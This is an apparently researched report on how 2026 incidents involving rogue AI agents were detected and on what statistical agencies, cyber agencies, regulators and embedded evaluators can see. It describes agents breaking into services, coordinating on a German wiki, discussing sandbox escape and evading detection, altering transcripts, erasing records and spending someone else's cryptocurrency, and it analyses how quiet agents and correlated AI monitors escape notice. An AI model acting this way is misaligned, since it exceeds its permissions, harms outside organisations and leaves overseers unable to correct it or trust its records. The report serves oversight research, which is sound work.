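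Two unrelated intruders might have found the same leaked credentials, but they were unlikely to have also used the same outside account and an OpenAI server. This match was much stronger evidence than any of the alerts. OpenAI found it partly by luck, because the attack that set off the alert on 19 July played no part in the break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken longer to make the connection.

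### Eighteen thousand posts on a forgotten wiki

DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began posting on it on 24 May. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues found about 18,000 of the agents' posts (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, 2026). The agents were doing timed searches for information, and the first posts were lists of useful links. From 16 June the agents wrote to each other directly, asking for answers and sharing results.

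*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a moderator noticed the agents' early posts and removed them as spam on 2 June. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June and resumed briefly at the start of July.

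At the normal rate of 20 edits a decade, two would fall on the same day by chance about once in 180 years if edits were independent. They aren't quite independent, because one person often makes several changes in a sitting. But the busiest week had more than 300,000 times the normal number of edits. CUSUM, or even a much cruder method, would have detected the change almost immediately.

The moderator's explanation was still sensible, because neglected wikis attract spam and lists of links look like spam. The later messages didn't fit that explanation, since spammers have no reason to ask each other for answers to a timed test, but a moderator deleting thousands of unwanted pages has little reason to read them.

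OpenAI appears to have understood what was happening much sooner than the public did. Von Arx and colleagues found that the first visits to the wiki from internet addresses linked to OpenAI came on 21 June, the day before the posts stopped. On 26 June, visits came from 33 such addresses. OpenAI did not mention the wiki publicly until outsiders had found it. SiliconANGLE quotes the company's explanation that it had historically treated misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions, "largely as a research question". Someone at OpenAI could therefore have identified the cause correctly but treated it only as a subject for research.

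Reuters' sources, whom Willison quotes, said that officials had kept the incident quiet for weeks and that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also reported that the incident had been kept quiet for weeks.

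After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside researchers looked for other agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, to suggest kinds of websites where agents might be able to leave text, and then searched those. They found the wiki this way, not by monitoring edits. Until late August, nobody outside OpenAI had known what the activity was. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states, less accurately, that nobody had noticed it. The researchers published their findings on 4 September, 103 days after the first post.

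Outsiders had three main reasons to suspect OpenAI, according to a Reuters article carried by Euronext. About half the agents had names that suggested a connection with the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees had also repeatedly visited the site, a forgotten German wiki. These visits were probably the best evidence, because anyone can invent a name, Microsoft's cloud has many customers, and few other people had any reason to look at the wiki in June. But outsiders had this clue only because somebody at OpenAI had already found the posts. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

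### Searching with known clues

Other people quickly found more sites once they had an example. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German AI researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours he was sharing sites that the researchers had missed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported the original group's further discoveries on 9 September. A day later, a group of volunteers counted at least 14 likely sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consisted of a few posts, and the volunteers could not trace most of them to a company.

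Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, instead examined public records from urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses for security threats. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified tens of thousands of scans that agents had apparently requested. The earliest strong evidence dates from 6 March, 11 weeks before the first post on DSEWiki. Records from that day show repeated attempts to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics, each using a more elaborate method after the last one failed. This pattern would be expected of an agent rather than a faulty program.

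The dates helped to show who was responsible, because much of the activity on urlquery.net collapsed on the same day as the activity on DSEWiki. An unrelated operator who stopped on a random day in a six-month period would have had about a 1 in 180 chance of picking that day. Cable and colleagues also found that the agents on both sites had sought data from many of the same places, but were less confident about some activity from November 2025. They found similar requests as late as 16 September, after OpenAI had announced stricter controls, but OpenAI's agents did not necessarily make them.

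Public records can also make an incident look less serious than it was. Cable and colleagues found records on urlquery.net of agents trying to hack an Australian government health website in June, but no sign that they succeeded. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, probably including that one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that the agents had accessed non-public information at an agency holding data on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told the government on 10 September.

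Investigators who started later worked faster because they already knew the mechanism, as with the second large Virginia power event. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the forensics company Asymmetric Security began its search after the news from Australia and within days had identified 55 websites from which agents had taken data. The first group had needed up to six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure to find and publish one. But most of the activity was months old by then, so faster investigation did little to shorten the delay between an event and its discovery.

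Transluce also searched a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), by Cable, Chiu and colleagues, describes agents probing the sites of the White House, several federal departments and five American states. Two crude hacking attempts failed, one against a Canadian agency, and the researchers found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

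In October, volunteers working with Transluce found agents searching historical newspapers and analysing a jazz recording to answer a test question. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both cases as "Model and operator unknown". In a third case they identified the models, which included two Chinese series and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Identifying a model does not show who was running it, especially if anyone can download the model.

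### What developers and testers found in their own records

OpenAI began reporting incidents under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six on one day (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October its list had reached 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that the company had discovered or disclosed them months later.

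In one of these incidents, on 26 June, a model made a payment with somebody else's cryptocurrency during a test. In its written reasoning, it had questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found the case in September, after the evidence had been in its records, in plain English, for more than two months.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the signals that OpenAI missed. Anthropic and Meta reported comparable cases after that breach. Anthropic disclosed incidents that affected three outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave agents permission to attack simulated networks and then identified 19 events in which they had exceeded that permission. According to OpenAI, two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another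 laboratory.

The table gives the delays in five of the cases, counted from the start of the activity.

| Case | Activity began | First noticed | Traced to OpenAI | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July, as an attack by AI agents | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| German wiki | 24 May | 2 June, as spam (9 days) | Probably by 21 June, inside OpenAI (28 days) | 4 September (103 days) |
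| Australian government | June | By 10 September | By 10 September (10–14 weeks) | 23 September (12–16 weeks) |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September (10–14 weeks) | September, from OpenAI's own records | Mid-October (about 16 weeks) |
| Scans on urlquery.net | 6 March | By 23 September | Partly, by 23 September | 23 September (201 days) |

The size of the anomaly had little to do with how quickly anyone explained it. The anomaly on the wiki was enormous, but the only person watching was a moderator who wanted the posts gone. Hugging Face had detailed logs, staff who could read them, and a strong reason to find the intruder. The 10 days in the Hugging Face case also make OpenAI's detection look better than it was, because they leave out the roughly eight weeks that had passed since an internal team first saw agents exchanging messages.

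### How many incidents there were

On 29 July OpenAI reported that its agents had accessed four accounts at four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and that it knew of no other incident as severe (Quartz (2026)). Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that by 2 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) adds that this figure covers only notifications sent by 26 September. The July report had greatly understated how widely the agents had acted without authorisation, though Hugging Face was still the worst case OpenAI had found. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes)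 of data and expected the review to take months.

A far larger number appeared on 26 September, soon after OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The total included failed attempts and tests in which researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

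Companies also run so many tests that even a low rate of problems can produce a large total. At a rate of 2%, for example, 500,000 test runs would produce 10,000 incidents to review. Mills reports that one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. But the task in those runs was impossible without escaping, so the rate cannot be applied to ordinary use.

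The various totals cannot be added together or compared, because each counts something different:

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 19 | Incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October |
| 55 | Websites that Asymmetric Security found agents had targeted |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified |
| Tens of thousands | Episodes under review at several organisations, including deliberate tests |

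Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses AI to summarise news reports. It has at least three entries for the German wiki case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges it with the attack on Hugging Face. A chart of incidents by year based on these entries would count one case several times and place two of the copies before it happened.

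### Agents that try to hide

The agents on DSEWiki were unusually easy to recognise. They used 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), and wrote messages that anyone could read. Volunteers found other sites by searching for the same names and phrases. That search would have missed an agent that used ordinary names or left no text.

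According to the Reuters article, the agents discussed how to evade detection and how to preserve their messages after someone shut them down. But they also needed to reach other agents that had no information about them and no agreed code. A person could also find and understand any message that such an agent could. An agent working alone, or a group that had already agreed on a secret signal, would not have this problem.

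Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches risks from AI, told Fortune (2026) the day after OpenAI's disclosure that the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. Investigators later reported that some agents had tried to alter their own transcripts. The investigators at Asymmetric Security also found evidence that agents had erased some records of their activity. Fortune also describes tests in which older models tried to disable oversight or deceive their developers after researchers strongly instructed them to pursue a goal. The agents of 2026 were therefore open mostly because their tasks rewarded communication, and it would be unwise to expect the same openness from agents with other aims.

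Hiding the agents' messages would not remove every trace. OpenAI and Hugging Face established their connection from credentials, an account and a server name, without needing the messages. A silent agent could leave the same clues, but investigators would still need a victim that noticed the intrusion and a developer willing to compare records.

Known cases are a poor guide to how many agents are hiding. Suppose that 100 groups of agents communicate openly and 100 hide, and that investigators find 60% of the open groups and 3% of the hidden ones. Of the 63 groups they find, 60 (95%) would be open. They might reasonably but wrongly conclude that agents rarely hide.

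Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed, which depends on the overlap between two searches. Suppose one team finds 20 websites that agents have used, a second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sites, so its 15 sites are probably about half of the total:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams know of 25 different sites, which suggests that they have missed about five. But the method assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find, and neither was true in September 2026. Volunteers used clues from the first group's data, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Neither team would have found sites where agents left no names or readable messages, so even another 100 of them would not have changed the estimate.

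Investigators could measure part of what they miss by planting harmless agents on websites, with the owners' consent, and counting how many an independent team found. If the team found 18 of 20 talkative agents but only 1 of 20 quiet ones, having no known cases of quiet agents would be very weak evidence that there were none. The result would apply only to the kinds of hiding the investigators thought to imitate.

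## What monitoring institutions can and cannot see

Volunteers and nonprofits found much of the AI agents' activity in 2026, although nobody had given them the job. Other institutions watch the economy, computer networks and AI companies as part of their regular work. These institutions all depend on others for information, which affects how late they learn of a change and what they miss.

| Institution | What it works from | Usual delay | Power to demand information | What it is likely to miss |
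|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agencies | Surveys, tax records and payrolls | One to four months, then revisions | Strong for some business surveys, weak for most household surveys | Work by AI that nobody sells |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Mostly reports from victims | Weeks to months | Varies by country | Quiet attacks, and victims who say nothing |
| AI regulators | Reports from developers | Days or weeks after a developer discovers an incident | Fines for not reporting | Rapid progress that harms nobody |
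| Evaluators inside AI companies | Internal data and interviews | Months | None beyond their agreement with the company | Anything outside the agreed scope |

### Statistical agencies

American statisticians normally publish their first estimate of GDP about four weeks after a quarter ends, so a change that began on 1 July would first appear in the GDP figures at the end of October. A change late in the quarter would hardly affect that estimate, because it covers all three months. If output jumped by 1% at the start of September and stayed there, average output for the quarter would be only a third of a per cent higher. That would add about 1.3 percentage points to the annualised growth rate, not much more than the 0.9 points by which statisticians revised their first estimate for the third quarter of 2026.

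Monthly job figures arrive sooner, but their categories are older than AI agents. The household survey counts only people, so it leaves out agents. American statisticians classify jobs using a 2018 list of occupations, and would still count a programmer who now directs 20 agents as a programmer. If the agents doubled their firm's output, productivity would rise, but the figures would not show why. The agents would appear only as spending on software or cloud computing.

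The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about their use of AI every two weeks since 2023, which is frequent for an official survey. But a firm can answer yes whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or agents run its whole accounts department. More detailed questions would help, though statisticians would have to write them before knowing which details mattered, then keep them the same for several years to build a baseline.

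### Cybersecurity agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its annual review on 3 November 2026. Its chief executive warned that AI was helping people find software weaknesses much faster, and noted that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting such weaknesses.

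Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Both statements could be accurate if attackers had started using AI without exploiting many more weaknesses overall. It seems at least as likely that victims' reports took weeks to arrive and show a pattern. If the rise began on 1 September, the public learned of it 12 weeks later.

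The NCSC advises organisations but does not regulate them, so it relies heavily on victims who notice an attack and choose to report it. Recent victims described attacks that used ready-made software for directing AI agents. The agents search exhaustively and learn quickly from failure, but they are noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that such attacks may become harder to detect if future tools are designed for stealth.

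Reports could fall even as attacks increased. Suppose there are 100 attacks a month and victims notice and report 80 of them. If quieter tools doubled the number of attacks but victims noticed and reported only 30%, the NCSC would hear of 60. An analyst who looked only at the reports would conclude that the problem had shrunk by a quarter.

The attacks since September also reveal little about the most advanced AI. People directed the attacks, often using cheap models that anyone can download, and exploited weaknesses that were already known. The rise in attacks is good evidence that criminals have adopted AI, but it would look much the same whether or not a company had a far more capable system in-house.

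### What developers must report

California's SB 53, a law passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the four kinds of incident that count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death or injury.
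- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

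Most of the incidents in 2026 would probably not qualify for a report. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Some of the agents tried to alter their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. Leaving messages on a neglected wiki would be even less likely to qualify. A model that could replace every researcher at its developer would not trigger a report if it behaved well.

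Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal website. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to discover that one of its models had spent somebody else's cryptocurrency. Even if the law had applied, a report filed on the last permitted day would have arrived 12 to 16 weeks after the payment.

SB 53 partly covers internal deployment. An incident report must state whether internal use of a model was involved. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A summary could reveal a serious danger that a company had identified in its own models. But the law does not specify which measures of AI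 research a company must include, so officials may be unable to compare summaries between companies or over time.

The public will learn much less than officials, who must restrict access to reports about internal use to staff who need the information. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the office must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year from January 2027. If officials reviewed an incident just after one of these reports, the public might wait a year for even an anonymous mention of it. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the same analysis. This could help when outsiders notice an AI's activity before its developer does.

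The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. Under a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The European Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

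It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that never leaves the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, including for their own use. But it exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market.

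The main question is whether an AI that helps to build its successor is doing scientific research or ordinary commercial work. If the same model also handled a company's legal or personnel work, the company would find it harder to argue that research was the model's sole purpose. The EU AI Act's scope is not entirely clear here, but the code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. If a company ran the model entirely outside the EU, the case for applying the Act would be weaker still.

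In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, partly because officials used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Even if companies have to comply, the timetable depends on a planned release, so it would set no date for access to a model that a company kept for its own research.

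### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can learn something about the pace of progress from public test results. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its combined index of benchmarks had risen almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and dated the acceleration to April 2024. Its data included models from November 2025, so the finding came at least a year and a half after the acceleration began. The acceleration roughly coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether AI was speeding up research or researchers had found a better method.

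Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. METR spent 11 weeks examining the question at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is probably the most detailed outside account of an AI company's research speed so far.

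METR reviewed internal test results, spending on computing power, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

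Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals and describe their importance, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. But even the researchers who saw the evidence thought much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

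*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of the difference private information can make. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 accurately, but a reader would find the second much more alarming.

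METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether a warning was due. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed.

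More access does not always bring agreement. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey whose questions were not detailed enough. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes what another Anthropic figure implies. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if the productivity gain were about ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed gain was fourfold, a doubling would require a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood's author guessed that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough. A fourfold gain could therefore mean that a doubling was far away or close.

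Evaluators now have more regular access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

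Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

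METR has contradicted Anthropic in public despite the ties, and it also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal agents. Staffing may improve, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR's access depends on the company's continued consent, whereas a bank cannot send its government examiners away. If a company withdrew consent, that decision would be informative, but outsiders would lose their best source when they most needed it.

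### Measuring how far AI research is automated

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in 2021 that governments should do much of this measurement themselves. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* argued that laws change too slowly to keep up with AI, and that officials would notice new dangers sooner if they continuously measured what AI could do and how people were using it. Britain, the United States and the EU have since set up public bodies that test models or supervise their developers. But the most detailed outside measurement of research inside a company has come from a nonprofit that the company invited in. Clark co-founded and works at Anthropic, one of the companies that governments would monitor under the proposal.

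*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a more specific proposal. It suggests 14 metrics, some for how much research AI does and others for how well people oversee that research. It defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If a laboratory's agents ran ten times as many experiments and its staff checked the same number as before, the gap would probably grow, though it might not if the agents also made far fewer mistakes.

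The table gives five of the metrics. The last column adds other possible reasons for a change.

| Metric | What would be a sign of automation or trouble | Who would use it | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power as a share of research spending | A rising share | Companies and governments | Chips become more expensive |
| How a company divides its computing power | More of it runs AI systems inside the company | Companies, governments and outside researchers | Staff switch to models that need more computing power |
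| Number and seniority of researchers | Falling numbers | Companies and outside researchers | Ordinary cost-cutting |
| AI's part in major research decisions | AI takes part in more of them | Companies and governments | Staff change their minds about which decisions are major |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | More attempts, or more serious ones | Companies and governments | Better detection |

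Companies would collect most of the data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments receive the more sensitive figures in confidence, possibly combined across the industry, while outside researchers estimate what they can from public sources. They also recommend reading the metrics together. For example, they would be especially worried if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects.

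Combining companies' figures would protect commercial secrets but could hide the company that mattered most. Suppose four companies each use 20% of their computing power to run AI researchers and a fifth uses 90%. The average is 34%, the same as if all five used 34%. An official would need the separate figures, or at least the highest one, to tell the two cases apart.

In the later paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues identify figures that could help detect the start of one, including the share of research contributions from AI and the pace of efficiency improvements. They suggest that companies might have to report these figures to governments and auditors in a standard form, and that governments could require independent auditors or supervisors to work inside some companies, as inspectors already do at American nuclear power plants. Because governments would require this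 arrangement, companies could not end it whenever they liked.

Neither proposal settles what officials should do with the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that nobody has established what value of these metrics would show excessive risk. Anthropic publishes several of them but has not proposed levels at which it would limit its use of AI. Without such levels, officials could watch automation rise from 26% to 50% to 80% and still argue at each point about whether to act. Any level they chose now would be partly a guess, but they could revise it as they learned more.

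### Nobody puts the signals together

Suppose a transition has begun and three institutions each have one weak sign of it. A statistical agency has odd productivity figures, a cybersecurity agency has more reports of attacks by AI agents, and a regulator has a summary that suggests much heavier use of AI inside one company. Each sign is three times as likely if there is a transition as if there isn't, and the signs are independent. An official who initially put the probability of a transition at 1% would raise it to only about 3% after seeing any one sign, but to about 21% after seeing all three.

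No public institution has the job of making this comparison. In the United States, the law generally forbids statisticians to pass a company's confidential survey answers to a regulator. California restricts reports on internal use, and evaluators have to leave out much of what they learn. Each restriction has a good reason. For example, firms would answer surveys less honestly if a regulator might read the answers. Intelligence agencies may come closest to combining such evidence, but outsiders would not know their conclusions.

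Institutions could share warnings without sharing the underlying data. For example, a statistical agency might report only that a group of industries had departed from its baseline. Somebody would still have to check whether the warnings were independent, since a single widely reported cyberattack could prompt victims to report more incidents and companies to review their internal use of AI.

### Reports that come too slowly

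California's summaries and most economic statistics arrive every three months. That is frequent enough if AI improves at a steady pace, but not if progress speeds up as the intelligence explosion model predicts. In the calculation described earlier, the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The table shows how many doublings a company would complete in each three-month period.

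| Months since the start | Doublings completed |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0 |
| 3–6 | 1 |
| 6–9 | 1 |
| 9–12 | 1 |
| 12–15 | 2 |
| 15–18 | 6 |

An official would see nothing remarkable in the first four reports and the first hint of accelerating progress in the fifth. Before the sixth arrived, the software would have improved by a further factor of 64. The later doublings are the least certain part of the calculation, but a milder form of the problem would remain if progress were only a few times faster than now. At ten times today's pace, a company would make about three years' worth of progress in the 113 days that passed before METR published its view of the July models.

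Governments could avoid much of this delay by linking reports to progress. For example, a company might have to report within a few days each time its software became twice as efficient, so reports would come more often as progress accelerated. Companies already test their models during development, so collecting the data should not be the main obstacle. Officials would still need enough time to understand each report, and the authority to respond, before the next one arrived.

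### Monitors that rely on AI

People cannot read everything that thousands of AI agents produce, so companies use other AI systems to search the records. Evaluators depend on AI too. METR says that AI companies have given it free access to their models, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. If a company's newest model does research that no other model can understand, an outside evaluator checking that research may have to ask the same model to explain it.

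Adding more AI monitors may help less than expected if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of an agent's harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those actions will get past both. But if developers built them from similar models and the second misses 80% of whatever the first misses, 8% will get past both. An agent that resembles its monitors might also be able to predict what they would overlook. Chan and colleagues say that using AI reliably to oversee AI is an unsolved problem, and that recent models have become harder to oversee.

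AI nevertheless makes monitoring much cheaper and faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI systems leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that companies can watch an agent continuously, which employees would not accept. AI could also take over routine research tasks, leaving people more time for oversight. In September 2026, outside investigators used AI to find websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages, some of them within hours.

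But attackers get the same benefits. According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC warns that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The investigators' searches worked well partly because people could check the results. If an AI reports that a wiki page contains an agent's messages, anybody can open the page and check. If it reports that it read a million log entries and found nothing wrong, nobody can confirm this without repeating much of the work. An AI monitor's alarms are therefore more trustworthy than its reports that nothing is wrong.

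When monitors report no sabotage, companies can estimate how much to trust that result by telling an AI to sabotage some research in a controlled setting and counting how often the monitors catch it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include this test among their 14 metrics, but they warn that it doesn't measure how often an AI would attempt sabotage without instructions, and that the artificial setting might change the AI's behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* adds that the test they describe focuses on whether automated systems notice the sabotage. A company could pass it even if none of its staff understood the research well enough to recognise a problem that the monitors had missed.

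## Why evidence may not produce agreement

Even with perfect monitoring, people who see the same evidence may disagree about what it means. One official could doubt that AGI exists, another could accept that it does but see no reason to act, and a third could be privately worried but wait for somebody else to speak first.

### The fire alarm argument

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in three of eight groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

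If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, of groups. The samples were small (the 10% was one student out of ten), but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. Students who stayed tended to say they hadn't thought it was really smoke. Each seems to have looked at the others, seen calm faces and concluded that nothing was wrong.

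Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of advanced AI, used this experiment in 2017 to argue that AGI has no fire alarm:

1. People are reluctant to react to a possible danger if others might think them foolish.
2. A fire alarm gets people out of a building mainly by making it socially safe to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it.
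3. No AI achievement will have this effect, because somebody can always reply that the task was easier than it looked.
4. Most experts will feel that AGI is far away until it arrives, because they judge by their own tools and knowledge rather than those of the leading project.
5. People who wait for an unmistakable sign will therefore wait until it is too late to help much.

Chess is an example of an achievement that stopped counting as evidence of general intelligence. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they learned mainly that chess did not require it.

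Experts have also badly misjudged how close an invention was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People remember these cases because the experts were wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that others who said "fifty years" were right, but he argues that an expert's doubts feel much the same whether the invention is near or distant, so we can learn little from them about when it will arrive.

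Evidence about AI may not produce public agreement, because what people say also depends on what they believe about each other. Suppose ten senior researchers all think that governments should step in, but each will say so only after two colleagues have. Nobody speaks, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they aren't worried. An alarming test result might make all ten more worried but still leave them silent. If two of them spoke, the other eight would follow, even without new evidence.

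### What real alarms do

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts accepts that fear of embarrassment probably makes people less cautious, but disputes that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed despite both the smoke and a ringing alarm. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers reportedly did not want to leave before they had paid or finished eating, though Grace is unsure how well the evidence supports this explanation for the deaths.

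Alarms may save lives for simpler reasons. They wake people and make an unpleasant noise. In a school or university, an alarm also means that someone in authority expects people to leave, so a student can walk out without looking frightened. Grace suspects that these effects matter more than any sudden common understanding that leaving is acceptable.

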